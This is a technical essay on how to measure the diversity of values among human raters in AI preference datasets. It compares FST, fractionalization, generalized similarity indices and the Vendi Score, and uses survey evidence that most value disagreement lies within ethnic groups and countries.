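A developer who uses the map or FST assigns the same values to every rater from a country. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture*, observe that researchers have traditionally treated cultures as if they coincided with countries, and often use the words interchangeably.

There is a case for comparing raters by country. *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* found that, in the 65 societies it covered, people of different religions within a society differed much less in their values than people in different countries did. The paper's explanation is that schools and mass media pass on a national culture to everyone.

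Muthukrishna and colleagues also calculated FST between regions of the same country. The average was 0.01 within the United States, 0.05 within China and 0.11 within India. India is only 0.093 from the United States, so two Indian regions typically differ more than the two countries do. Some regional samples had little more than a hundred people, so their distances are uncertain, but a single set of values clearly suits American raters better than Indian ones. Inglehart and Welzel usually compared national averages, but to get more data on Islamic societies they split the Nigerian and Indian samples into Muslims and non-Muslims and treated each Muslim group as a separate country.

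According to *The Impact of Fractionalization on Cultural Distance Measures* (2015), high ethnic and linguistic fractionalization also undermines the statistics used to measure cultural distances between countries, and those distances change over time. Country averages are therefore least reliable in countries with many ethnic and linguistic groups.

Raters may also differ from the general population of their countries, a problem that better national data would not solve. The survey describes Nigerians in general, whereas PRISM's Nigerian-born participants speak English, live abroad and do paid studies online.

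Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge another criticism, that the map encourages cultural essentialism (the idea that a people has a fixed character) and stigmatizes developing countries. The World Values Survey's own account gives the criticism some support, since it calls movement up and to the right on the map an "emancipatory moral progression". That judgement doesn't affect the distances between countries. Essentialism is the more serious criticism of a similarity index, because the index assigns everyone in a country the same position.

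### Why scaling matters

FST can in theory reach 1, but every distance from the United States or China that Muthukrishna and colleagues report is below 0.3. An analyst could use 1 − FST as the similarity, or first divide FST by the largest of these distances, 0.262. A third option is to subtract the square root of FST from 1. If the populations in the abortion example had split 90–10 and 10–90, the gap between them would have doubled from 40 to 80 points, but FST would have quadrupled from 0.16 to 0.64. Its square root would have doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, in proportion to the gap.

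| Pair | FST | r = 1 − FST | r = 1 − FST/0.262 | r = 1 − √FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 0.026 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| United States and India | 0.093 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| United States and China | 0.150 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| United States and Egypt | 0.234 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| China and Qatar | 0.262 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.49 |

Depending on how distance is converted to similarity, the same survey answers make Americans and Egyptians fairly similar, at 0.77, or very dissimilar, at 0.11. The conversion can also change which of two pools scores higher. Sweden and Colombia have an FST of 0.261, and the United States is 0.115 from Sweden and 0.102 from Colombia. With r = 1 − FST, a pool split evenly between Swedes and Colombians has a C of 0.13, and adding an equal number of Americans lowers it to 0.11. With r = 1 − √FST, adding the Americans raises C slightly,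 from 0.255 to 0.260. The survey answers alone therefore don't determine whether adding Americans makes this pool more diverse.

Dividing by the largest distance is particularly risky if the analyst takes that distance from the pool itself. Two groups at distance 1 have similarity r = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 when the largest distance is 2. If a new group joins and raises the largest distance to 4, the similarity of the original two rises to 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, although neither has changed.

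Dividing by the largest distance in the pool can make C fall when the pool becomes more varied. For example, three groups of equal size at 0, 1 and 2 on a scale of values have a largest distance of 2 and a C of 0.44. Adding a fourth group of the same size at 4 doubles the pool's range, but C drops to 0.41 because dividing by 4 instead of 2 halves the distances between the first three groups. If the divisor had been 4 in both cases, C would have risen from 0.22 to 0.41.

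Kogut and Singh's formula, the most popular way of turning Hofstede's scores into distances, has a related weakness, because the distance between two countries depends on which other countries are in the data. The formula squares the difference between the two countries on each dimension, divides it by the variance of that dimension across all the countries, and averages the results. A difference of 10 points therefore counts as 1 if the variance is 100 but as 0.25 if it is 400.

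The solution is to choose the divisor in advance, without using data from the pool, and publish it with the index. If the divisor is at least as large as every distance, C is the average distance between two random raters divided by a constant. Changing the constant then changes the value of C but not the ranking of pools.

### Questionnaires for the raters

A developer can ask the raters about their values instead of relying on national averages. One common questionnaire comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguishes ten basic human values, including security, tradition and self-direction. To compare two groups, an analyst can average each group's answers on every value, take the average gap between the groups, and divide it by the width of the answer scale. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the similarity, r. If the groups differ by an average of 1 point on a scale from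 1 to 6, r is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Adding raters to the pool doesn't change the divisor, because the width of the scale is fixed. If the averages might hide a split within a group, the analyst can calculate FST from the raters' answers instead.

Questionnaires measure the values of the raters themselves, including any who are untypical of their countries. Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier research in which raters' moral values predicted safety labels better than broad demographic categories did. But they use the map because they consider it too costly to collect individual values at scale.

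People also don't always apply the values they endorse. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited over 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants completed questionnaires based on Schwartz's and Hofstede's frameworks, then stated which values they would put first in situations involving topics such as family and work. Their questionnaire profiles only weakly predicted these priorities, which could reverse from one topic to another. For example, two people who both rate family duty highly may disagree about whether a daughter should give up her job to care for a parent. Similarity measured with a general questionnaire may therefore be too high or too low for the prompts in a particular dataset. Questions about the situations in those prompts would be a better basis.

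Raters' explanations of their choices can also show how similar two groups are. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, group annotations by the reasons attached to them. In one version, an algorithm clusters reasons with similar wording and meaning. In another, a language model assigns each reason to one or more of Schwartz's ten values, and psychologists who checked a sample agreed with 95% of the assignments. An analyst could then compare how often two groups of raters appeal to each value. Parappan and Henao also allow grouping by age, ethnicity or location, but treat these only as proxies for values.

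### Agreement on the same items

The most direct evidence of similarity between two groups is how often their members give the same rating to the same response. This requires both groups to rate the same items, which they don't do in many datasets. Saakyan and colleagues found only eight safety datasets that record both the demographics and the geography of their raters. In one of these, CulturalFrames, raters from each culture judged a different set of images, so we can't use it to measure how often people from two countries agree about the same item. PRISM has the same limitation.

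Suppose a dataset allows the comparison, and two people from the same country agree on 70% of items while two people from different countries agree on 56%. The formula for C gives each group a similarity of 1 with itself, so the analyst divides the between-country agreement by the within-country agreement and gets r = 0.56/0.70 = 0.8. If people agree more often with the other group than with their own, r exceeds 1 and the analyst has to cap it at 1.

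Rating errors and qualities of the text such as fluency affect these figures, as do the raters' values. Methods based on agreement also need many ratings from each combination of culture and demographic group, as Saakyan and colleagues note, but few datasets have enough.

### The circularity problem

Basing similarity on agreement is also circular if the index is then used to explain disagreement in the same ratings. In the example above, suppose the pool is split evenly between the two countries. Two random raters come from the same country half the time and agree on 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 63% of items, so they disagree on 37%. If the analyst uses 0.70 and 0.56 as the similarities, C is also 0.37, and the two figures would match whatever the raters had chosen. Rescaling the similarities so that each group's similarity with itself is 1 changes C to 0.10, but C still comes entirely from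 the ratings it is meant to predict.

Such an index is useful for summarizing a finished dataset, but it can't help a developer decide whom to recruit, because it can only be calculated once the ratings exist. Its match with disagreement is also not evidence that discounted indices work.

Survey-based measures can also be circular. An earlier version of Muthukrishna and colleagues' paper reported that cultural distance from the United States predicted how much importance people attach to obedience and creativity. The researchers removed these results from the final version because the distances and both outcomes came from World Values Survey questions. Similarities based on raters' explanations are partly circular too if the explanations accompany the ratings under study.

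The remedy is to estimate similarity on one set of items and measure disagreement on another. Splitting a survey's questions this way loses little information, because answers to different questions tend to be correlated. Muthukrishna and colleagues recalculated their distances many times, each time using a random half of the questions. The results correlated with the full-survey distances at 0.95 for distances from the United States and 0.87 for distances from China. The values typically shifted by 0.013 and 0.026 respectively, which the researchers call small. But the United States and Canada are only 0.026 apart, so half the questions may be enough to distinguish Canada from Egypt but not from Australia.

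Setting items aside costs more with ratings, because people have been paid to judge each item. An even split of Community Alignment's 2,582 shared prompts would leave 1,291 for each purpose. The number of similarities to estimate also grows quickly with the number of groups. Five countries form 10 pairs, but PRISM's 75 countries of birth form 2,775 pairs, most of which would have too few raters for a reliable estimate even without a split.

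The analyst also has to decide how different the two sets of items should be. If both contain the same mixture of topics, the test is easy, and passing it is weak evidence that the index works on other topics. If one set is about religion and the other about politics, the test is harder. Yao and colleagues found that priorities can reverse between topics, which suggests that many similarities would not carry over. Using the same people for both sets is also a problem because a group that rates everything generously will do so in both. To show that an index works for raters who have not yet been hired, a developer would need new raters as well as new items.

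## Can diversity be measured without sorting raters into groups?

F and C both require the analyst to put each rater in a group. C can count Danes and Norwegians as similar, but it treats all Danes as identical. If the analyst has a similarity for every pair of raters, the same formula can be applied to individual raters instead of groups.

### One minus the average similarity

The economists Walter Bossert, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Eliana La Ferrara set out an index of this kind in *A Generalized Index of Fractionalization*. For n people, the analyst fills in a table with n rows and n columns, called a similarity matrix. The entry sᵢⱼ is the similarity of person i to person j, from 0 to 1, and everyone has a similarity of 1 to themselves. The generalized index is

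G = 1 − (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

G is one minus the average entry in the matrix, which makes it the expected dissimilarity of two people drawn at random.

Suppose two of the three raters in a pool are identical and the third has nothing in common with them. Five of the nine entries are 1 and four are 0, so G is 1 − 5/9 = 4/9. F is also 4/9 for two groups with shares of 2/3 and 1/3. The two indices always match when every similarity is 0 or 1, because raters with a similarity of 1 then form groups that have nothing in common. If the third rater's similarity to the other two rises to 0.5, G falls to 2/9, as does C for the same two groups. F and C are therefore special cases of G in which everyone in a group is identical.

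Bossert and colleagues prove that G, or G multiplied by a positive constant, is the only index that satisfies four axioms:

- Normalization: the index is 0 if everyone is identical and positive if everyone is wholly dissimilar.
- Anonymity: swapping two people's places in the matrix makes no difference.
- Additivity: changing the similarity of one pair has the same effect on the index whatever the similarities of the other pairs.
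- Replication invariance: if everyone is wholly dissimilar, replacing each person with the same number of identical copies makes no difference.

If the index is additive, it must be a constant plus a weighted sum of the similarities. Anonymity makes the weights equal, normalization fixes the constant, and replication invariance determines how the weights shrink as the population grows.

Additivity is the axiom most open to doubt. Bossert and colleagues point out that economists use similar axioms in game theory, cost sharing and bargaining, but this is stronger evidence that the axiom is convenient than that it is true. Additivity rules out any index that depends on how the similarities fit together, for example, on whether two people who each resemble a third also resemble each other.

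The size of the pool also affects G slightly, because the matrix pairs each person with themselves. Ten completely dissimilar raters have a G of 0.9, and a thousand have a G of 0.999. Multiplying G by n/(n − 1) removes this effect and gives the average dissimilarity between two different people.

### What changed in the United States

Bossert and colleagues applied the index to heads of household in a 5% sample of the 1990 American census. They combined each person's race, household income, years of education and employment status into one score. To calculate the similarity of two people, they divided the gap between the two scores by the largest gap in the national sample and subtracted the result from 1. For comparison, they calculated F by race and a version of C that used racial groups and each group's average score.

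| Rank out of 51 | F by race | C with racial groups | G with individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 1 | 13 | 42 |
| District of Columbia | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| California | 5 | 14 | 30 |
| Nevada | 25 | 29 | 51 |
| Kentucky | 35 | 42 | 5 |
| West Virginia | 47 | 47 | 13 |

The correlation between F and G was 0.59. Hawaii and California fell because incomes, education and employment differ less between races there than in other states.

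West Virginia shows the effect of dropping racial groups most clearly. It ranks 47th on both indices that use them but 13th on G. Two random heads of household there are the same race 93% of the time, so its high rank on G probably comes from differences between people of the same race, which the other two indices don't measure. Variation within races also seems to explain Kentucky's rise better than differences between races, the explanation Bossert and colleagues give, because Kentucky falls to 42nd when C takes differences between races into account.

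These ranks depend on small differences, since G ranges only from 0.064 to 0.077 across the states. The range is narrow partly because G is calculated by dividing by the largest gap in the whole country, and most pairs of people are far closer than that. The characteristics are also mostly economic circumstances rather than values. The study is good evidence that comparing individuals can change a ranking, but it doesn't test whether the new ranking better reflects people's disagreements.

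### Effective numbers

F, C and G are hard to compare because their values bunch up near 1. If a pool of 100 equally common, wholly dissimilar viewpoints loses 90 of them, F falls only from 0.99 to 0.90, while the effective number, 1/(1 − F), falls from 100 to 10. For this reason, Jost argues in *Entropy and diversity* that indices such as F are not diversities and that ecologists should convert them to effective numbers. When raters are grouped by country, PRISM and Community Alignment have similar F scores, but their effective numbers are about 10 and 4.5.

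Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, define a family of effective numbers that take account of similarity. They begin with how ordinary each species is, meaning its expected similarity to a random member of the community. For a rater, this is the average of that rater's row in the similarity matrix. Averaging ordinariness over the whole pool gives a number that is high when people are alike, and its reciprocal is the diversity:

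D = (Σᵢ pᵢ aᵢ^(q − 1))^(1/(1 − q))

Here aᵢ is the ordinariness of rater i and pᵢ is the rater's weight, which is 1/n if everyone counts equally. The number q, called the order, sets the kind of average. At order 2 the average is the ordinary mean, and D is 1/(1 − G), or 1/(1 − C) if the raters are in groups. The formula doesn't work directly at order 1 or at infinity, so Leinster and Cobbold use its limits. At infinity, D is 1 divided by the highest ordinariness in the pool.

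This approach also works when nobody can say where one group ends and another begins. In Leinster and Cobbold's example, biologists can measure how genetically similar two microbial samples are, even though they disagree about what counts as a microbial species. Similarly, an analyst can compare two raters' answers without deciding how many value systems exist.

Consider four raters in two identical pairs, with a similarity of 0.5 between people from different pairs:

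| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rater 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Rater 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The entries add up to 12 and average 0.75, so G is 0.25 and its effective number is 1/0.75 = 1.33. Every rater has an ordinariness of 0.75, so every kind of average gives the same result, and Leinster and Cobbold's diversity is 1.33 at every order.

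### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, get a different effective number from the same matrix. They divide every entry by n and calculate the eigenvalues of the result. These are n numbers, adding up to 1, that measure how much each of several independent patterns contributes to the matrix. The Vendi Score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

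In the example, one pattern is what all four raters have in common, with an eigenvalue of 0.75. Another is the contrast between the two pairs, with an eigenvalue of 0.25. The remaining two eigenvalues are 0 because the second member of each pair adds nothing new. The entropy is 0.562, and its exponential is 1.75.

A later extension of the Vendi Score separates the two causes of the gap between 1.33 and 1.75. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) defines a Vendi Score for every order, with the original at order 1. At order 2, the score is 1 divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues, or 1/(0.5625 + 0.0625) = 1.60. That sum always equals the average squared similarity, so a similarity of 0.5 counts as only 0.25. Squaring the similarities therefore raises the score from 1.33 to 1.60, and moving from order 2 to order 1 raises it to 1.75.

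The Vendi Score also depends on whether raters' values on different questions are correlated. Suppose four raters answer one yes-or-no question about religion and another about taxes, and their similarity is the share of questions on which they agree. In the first pool, two raters say yes to both questions and two say no to both. In the second, each rater gives a different combination of answers. G is 0.50 for both pools, and its effective number is 2. The Vendi Score is 2 for the first pool and 2.83 for the second, where the answers are uncorrelated.

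Friedman and Dieng consider it a weakness that average dissimilarity ignores correlations of this kind. But G seems to be the better measure of value disagreement. Both pools split evenly on each question, so a reward model would learn the same thing from either pool's combined choices. The Vendi Score is more useful to a developer who wants to know how many different combinations of values a pool contains.

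Splitting a group into identical halves changes the group count and F, but not the Vendi Score or Leinster and Cobbold's diversity.

### Rare viewpoints and the choice of order

Suppose two pools each have 100 raters, and people with different viewpoints have nothing in common. One pool splits evenly between two viewpoints. In the other, 80 people share a viewpoint and the remaining 20 split evenly among four more. Pasarkar and Dieng prove that the eigenvalues in such cases are simply the shares of the viewpoints, so the Vendi Score and Leinster and Cobbold's diversity give the same results:

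| Order | Two viewpoints, 50 raters each | One viewpoint with 80 raters, four with 5 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.18 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.54 |
| Infinity | 2 | 1.25 |

Order 0 counts the viewpoints and ignores how common each one is, as a group count does. Higher orders give less weight to rare viewpoints, and at infinity only the most common one matters. The lopsided pool is more diverse at orders 0 and 1, and the even pool is more diverse at order 2 and above. G corresponds to order 2, so a developer who reports only G is giving rare viewpoints little weight. Like C, G is better for predicting disagreement than for checking whether a small minority's views are present.

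Pasarkar and Dieng give the example of a collection of coloured shapes with four classes, one of them very rare. The original Vendi Score stays near 3, while scores of lower order correctly give 4. They recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring the diversity of generated images. But raters make mistakes, and a low order can count each person's mistakes as a rare viewpoint. At order 0, the Vendi Score is the number of eigenvalues above zero. If careless clicks make every rater slightly different from the others, this score can equal the number of raters, even if they all hold the same values.

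Low orders can also need larger samples. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) proves that the number of dimensions the similarities involve doesn't affect how fast scores of order 2 and above approach their true value. At order 1, the sample needed grows in proportion to that number.

Leinster and Cobbold recommend plotting diversity against the order instead of choosing a single order. They compare butterflies in the canopy and the understorey of an Ecuadorian rainforest. If all species are treated as completely different from each other, the canopy is at least as diverse as the understorey at practically every order. If species of the same genus are given a similarity of 0.5, the understorey is more diverse above an order of about 1. This is because 72% of the canopy butterflies belong to a single genus, compared with 41% in the understorey. Leinster and Cobbold acknowledge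 that they chose 0.5 arbitrarily. A plot for a pool of raters would also depend on the similarities assigned between them, so plotting every order doesn't remove the need to justify those similarities.

### Enough answers to compare every pair

PRISM's 1,500 participants form about 1.1 million pairs. A computer can easily handle a matrix of that size, but few datasets contain enough information to fill it in.

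Ideally, every rater would rate every item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) describes DICES-350 as a rare example of such a dataset. Its 123 raters each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, so the analyst can compare all 7,503 pairs of raters on the full set. The paper also uses a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, which 17,280 people rated in batches of 20. Two raters who worked on different batches have no items in common, so the analyst can't compare them directly.

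Even when two raters share a batch, 20 items are too few for a precise comparison. If they would agree 60% of the time in the long run, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points with 20 items and 5 points with 350. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Language Models to Measure Instruction Quality* (2024) reports correlations between pairs of people who rated the same samples of teaching, and these show how erratic such estimates can be. On one aspect of teaching, a rater's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one colleague's, based on 30 shared samples, and −0.08 with another's, based on 28. Some pairs had no valid correlation because their shared samples had all received the same rating.

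Incomplete data causes a further problem for the Vendi Score, which requires a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Suppose an analyst estimates each pair's similarity from different items and finds a similarity of 0.9 between raters 1 and 2, 0.9 between raters 2 and 3, and 0 between raters 1 and 3. One eigenvalue is then about −0.09. The logarithm of a negative number isn't a real number, so the score is undefined. G has no such requirement, and because it is an average, errors in the individual similarities partly cancel out.

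G also doesn't require a complete matrix if similarity is the share of questions on which two people give the same answer. For each question, the analyst calculates the probability that two people answer differently, as for FST, and then averages these probabilities. If a pool splits 70–30 on one question and 50–50 on another, G is the average of 0.42 and 0.50, or 0.46. Different people can answer different questions, provided those who answer each one are a random sample of the pool. Community Alignment's shared prompts have at least ten raters each, which gives at least 45 pairs per prompt. But using the result to predict disagreement in the same ratings would be circular.

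Questionnaires are the easiest way to compare every pair of raters, since everyone can answer the same questions. For example, PRISM's participants all scored the same traits of a language model, so an analyst could use the gaps between two participants' scores to measure how similar they are. The analyst could also compare written profiles of the raters' values.

Another option is to estimate the missing similarities with a model. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) does this for people who rate Community Notes, which are notes that users of the social network X add to misleading posts. It uses matrix factorization, which represents each rater and each note by a list of numbers, chosen so that together the lists reproduce the known ratings. It then compares the raters' lists, each 200 numbers long, so it can compare two people who never rated the same note. But 20 ratings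 are too few to determine 200 numbers, so if someone has given only 20, much of their estimated similarity to others would come from the model's assumptions.

### Uses on human opinions and on model outputs

In the most relevant application to human opinions, the economists Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015), in *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, calculated the probability that two random people from the same country answer a random World Values Survey question differently. This probability is G with similarity based on matching answers. The study covered 76 countries, with an average of 294 questions per country about norms, values and attitudes.

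The researchers found no correlation across countries between this measure and F for ethnic and linguistic groups, because most variation in values lies within ethnic groups. The American Economic Association's *Diverse countries, diverse cultures* cites Egypt as a country with many ethnicities but a fairly homogeneous culture.

This is stronger evidence against ethnic fractionalization as a measure of value diversity than the results for American states, because it uses people's opinions instead of their incomes and education. But it concerns national populations, and a pool recruited from many countries may behave differently. Matching answers is also a crude measure of similarity for questions with a scale, because it treats someone who rates abortion 4 out of 10 as equally different from someone who rates it 5 and someone who rates it 10.

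Nobody seems to have published a Vendi Score for a pool of human raters. Researchers have mostly used the score on text, images and other things that models or people produce. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) studies opinions, but ones written by language models. Yao gave seven models 100 open-ended questions and asked them to answer as various characters. Another model extracted the individual opinions from the answers, and Yao measured how different those opinions were. A one-sentence description of a character's occupation produced most of the gain in diversity, and adding details such as age and race didn't consistently increase it. The experiment measured how models respond to descriptions of people, so it doesn't show that demographic details are uninformative about real people.

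Yao's methods are still useful for studying raters. The Vendi Score tends to rise with the number of opinions, so Yao repeatedly took random samples of equal size from each condition and averaged their scores. A comparison between PRISM and Community Alignment would need the same adjustment. The score can also be uncertain for a small collection. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports an order-2 Vendi Score of 12.0 for 73 website designs, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.1 to 15.0. The paper warns against the usual bootstrap, which resamples with replacement, because the duplicates make the collection look less diverse than it is.

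Yao's way of measuring the similarity of two opinions could miss value disagreements between raters. Yao converted each opinion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings. The embeddings of "abortion should be legal" and "abortion should be illegal" may be close together because the sentences share a topic and most of their words, even though two raters who held these opinions would clearly disagree in their values.

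## How much value disagreement lies within groups?

C sets each group's similarity with itself at 1, so only pairs of raters from different groups add to its score. Indices that compare individual raters avoid this assumption, but they need data on each rater's values, and developers often have only group labels. How much value diversity C leaves out then depends on how often people in the same group disagree.

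### A question with a 20-point gap

Suppose a pool contains two groups of equal size, A and B, and everyone answers one yes-or-no question about abortion. In group A 40% say yes, and in group B 60% do. Two members of A disagree if one says yes and the other says no, which happens 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). The same is true of two members of B. A member of A and a member of B disagree 52% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). Half of all random pairs are mixed, so the overall rate of disagreement is 50%.

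A 20-point gap makes people only four percentage points more likely to disagree with someone from the other group than with someone from their own, though it would look like a sharp divide in an opinion poll. The between-group share, FST, is (0.50 − 0.48)/0.50, or 4%.

What an index makes of this pool depends on the similarities the analyst enters. The last column gives the result if both groups were split 50–50, so that group membership carried no information about opinions:

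| Similarities used | Groups at 40% and 60% yes | Both groups at 50% yes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between groups, self-similarity set to 1 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Agreement between groups divided by agreement within them | 0.04 | 0 |
| Agreement between and within groups, as observed | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With self-similarity set to 1, the index is 1 − (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.48) = 0.26, about half the true rate of disagreement. It also measures the gap between the groups poorly, since closing the gap completely lowers the index only to 0.25. Most of the score comes from half of the pairs being mixed. Dividing the pool into ten groups, each split 50–50, would raise the index to 0.45 without changing anyone's opinion.

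C can fail the splitting test because every group here contains people who disagree. It is guaranteed to pass only if the people in the split group are identical, as the proof in *Schoenberg-Rao distances* (2020) assumes.

Dividing the agreement between groups by the agreement within groups gives a similarity of 0.48/0.52 = 0.92 and an index of 0.04. This version passes the splitting test, but 0.04 is far below the observed 0.50 chance that two raters disagree. The index matches that chance only when it uses the true self-similarity of 0.52, which gives 1 − (0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.48) = 0.50.

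### Splitting the distance between two people

The same split works on any scale of values. Let x and y be the positions of two random people, the first from group g and the second from group h, and let μ stand for a group's average. The gap between the two people has three pieces:

x − y = (x − μg) + (μg − μh) − (y − μh)

Squaring this gives the square of each piece plus some products of different pieces. The products average out to zero, because people's deviations from their own group's average sum to zero and the two draws are independent. With σ² for the variance inside a group, this leaves

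E(x − y)² = σg² + σh² + (μg − μh)²

Averaging over all pairs of groups, weighted by their shares of the pool, gives

E(x − y)² = 2 Σg pg σg² + Σg Σh pg ph (μg − μh)²

The sum containing the variances is the within-group part, and the sum containing the averages is the between-group part. The between-group part has the form of Rao's quadratic entropy, with squared distances between group averages as the dissimilarities. An index that uses those distances therefore measures only the between-group part, no matter how good the data are.

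The total is twice the variance of the whole pool, as Eguchi showed for species, so the split is the law of total variance multiplied by two. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) applies that law to text from language models, treating each model as a group. The study weights every model equally, and its split is exact when each model contributes the same number of responses. Groups of raters are rarely the same size, so the analyst needs each group's actual share of the pool.

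If yes counts as 1 and no as 0 on the abortion question, the squared distance between two people is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree, so its average is the probability that they disagree. Each group has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the within-group part is 2 × 0.24 = 0.48. The between-group part is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. Questions with more than two answers work the same way if the analyst treats each answer as a separate yes-or-no variable, adds up the results and halves the total, because each disagreement is counted twice. *Analysis of Gene Diversity in Subdivided Populations* (Nei, 1973) gives a within-group and between-group split for genes with any number of variants.

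When two equal-sized groups lie equally far above and below 50%, the between-group share is the square of the gap, so a gap of 10 points gives only 1%. Group size also matters. If group A made up 95% of the pool, the same 20-point gap would give a share of 0.8%. A low FST can mean that the groups hold similar values, or that one group is much larger than the rest.

### Ethnic groups in 76 countries

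The fullest estimate of the between-group share for ethnic groups comes from Desmet and colleagues, who studied 76 countries and found no link between ethnic and cultural diversity. They published the study in the *American Economic Review* in 2017, but the figures below are from the 2015 working paper.

The researchers pooled five waves of the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, from 1981 to 2008. They kept every question on norms, values and attitudes except those that countries had worded differently or that concerned one country's circumstances. This left 808 questions. Using nearly every question guards against choosing ones that suit a conclusion, but it also gives trivial questions the same weight as important ones.

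Defining ethnic groups took more judgement. The survey records both ethnicity and language, but neither works in every country. In Zambia, more than 99% of respondents are "Black" but they speak 18 languages, while in Venezuela everyone speaks Spanish and the recorded divisions are racial. For each country, the researchers used whichever variable came closer to existing classifications, including the list in Fearon's *Ethnic and Cultural Diversity by Country* (2003).

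They first tested whether ethnicity predicts people's answers after accounting for age, sex, education and income. It did so at the 5% significance level for 43% of the combinations of question and country, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The figure was 67% in South Asia and 17% in Latin America. But age, sex, education and income together explained only 2.7% of the variation in answers, and adding ethnicity raised this to only 4.1%. Ethnicity could be significant so often while explaining so little because a typical country had about 1,500 respondents per question, enough to detect quite small differences between groups.

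In Desmet and colleagues' data, cultural diversity (the chance that two people from the same country disagree on a question) averaged 0.53 and ranged from 0.43 in Jordan to 0.60 in Zambia. It was almost uncorrelated with ethnic fractionalization (−0.03), which ranged from 0 to 0.85. Pakistan is ethnically diverse with fairly uniform values, and South Korea is the reverse. Cultural diversity correlated much more strongly with democracy (0.59) and with the share of Muslims in the population (−0.60).

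The lack of correlation doesn't seem to depend on the choice of questions. The highest correlation for any topic was 0.30, for questions about how people perceive their lives. The lowest was −0.26, for religion and morals, where one might expect ethnic labels to work best. A set of just nine questions popular with economists, about trust, obedience in children, belief in hell and similar matters, gave a correlation of −0.22.

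### FST and the chi-squared index

*Breakdowns of social consensus* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortin and Wacziarg, 2016) reports an average FST of 0.012 across the 76 countries, meaning that 1.2% of the variation in culture was between ethnic groups and 98.8% was within them. For two equal-sized groups whose agreement with a statement averages 50%, a 1.2% share corresponds to a gap of about 11 percentage points. India had the highest between-group share, at 5.9%. The average share was between 1% and 1.7% for every topic, including religion and national identity.

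FST has a known defect in that it can be lower for groups that overlap less, if their members disagree more among themselves. Desmet and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary societies, each with two equal ethnic groups and one question with four possible answers, a to d. In the first society, 10% of one group choose a and 90% choose b, and the other group has those percentages reversed. In the second society, one group splits evenly between a and b, and the other splits evenly between c and d. The second society's groups have no answers in common, but its FST is 0.33, compared with 0.64 in the first. Its members disagree so much within their own groups that the between-group part can't be a large share of the total.

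The researchers therefore also calculated a chi-squared index. For one question it is

χ² = Σs ws Σj (wsj − wj)² / wj

where ws is group s's share of the population, wsj is the share of that group giving answer j, and wj is the share of the whole country giving it. The index is 0 if every group answers as the country does, and it grows as groups depart from the national pattern. It gives 0.64 and 1 for the imaginary societies, which is the right order. On questions with two answers it always equals FST, so for the 40–60 example it is 0.04.

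In practice the defect hardly matters. The two indices have a correlation of 0.98 across countries, so they rank countries almost identically. The average χ² is higher, at 0.029, mostly because of questions with many answer options, and it is 0.0125 on yes-or-no questions.

Sampling explains part of these scores. Even if groups hold identical values, small samples of them will differ by chance. On a yes-or-no question, chance alone produces an average χ² (and FST) of roughly the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of respondents. With five groups and 1,500 respondents, that is about 0.3%, or roughly a quarter of the 1.2%. The paper's formulas don't correct for this. For a pool like PRISM, with 1,500 people from 75 countries of birth, chance would produce 74/1,500, or about 5%, which a developer could easily mistake for a real difference between countries.

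Careless answers, by contrast, lower the share of variation that lies between groups. If 10% of respondents in the 40–60 example tick the wrong box, the groups appear to be at 42% and 58%, and the share falls from 4% to 2.6%. Some of the 98.8% within groups must therefore be error, and some must come from different readings of the questions rather than disagreement about values. Still, the error would have to be implausibly large for ethnicity to account for most of the disagreement in values.

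### Countries as groups

Preference datasets report countries more often than ethnic groups. When Desmet and colleagues repeated the calculation with countries as the groups, FST was 0.074, about six times as high as for ethnic groups. Country is clearly the more informative label, but more than 92% of the variation still lies within countries. By a rough calculation, mixing countries adds little disagreement. If two people from the same country disagree on 53% of questions, and within-country disagreement is 92.6% of the total, two people drawn from all the countries together disagree on about 57%.

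The difference between Jordan (0.43) and Zambia (0.60) is much larger than that. On this evidence, a developer who wants raters to disagree more would gain more from recruiting in a country where people already disagree a lot than from adding countries. Some combinations of countries would add more disagreement than the average, since some pairs can differ widely in their values. Muthukrishna and colleagues measured a distance of 0.234 between the United States and Egypt, but that still leaves over three quarters of the disagreement within the two countries.

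If people disagree equally often inside every group, leaving out within-group disagreement lowers every pool's total by the same amount. This exaggerates the differences between pools but doesn't change their ranking. However, the Jordanian and Zambian figures suggest that people often disagree more within some groups than within others.

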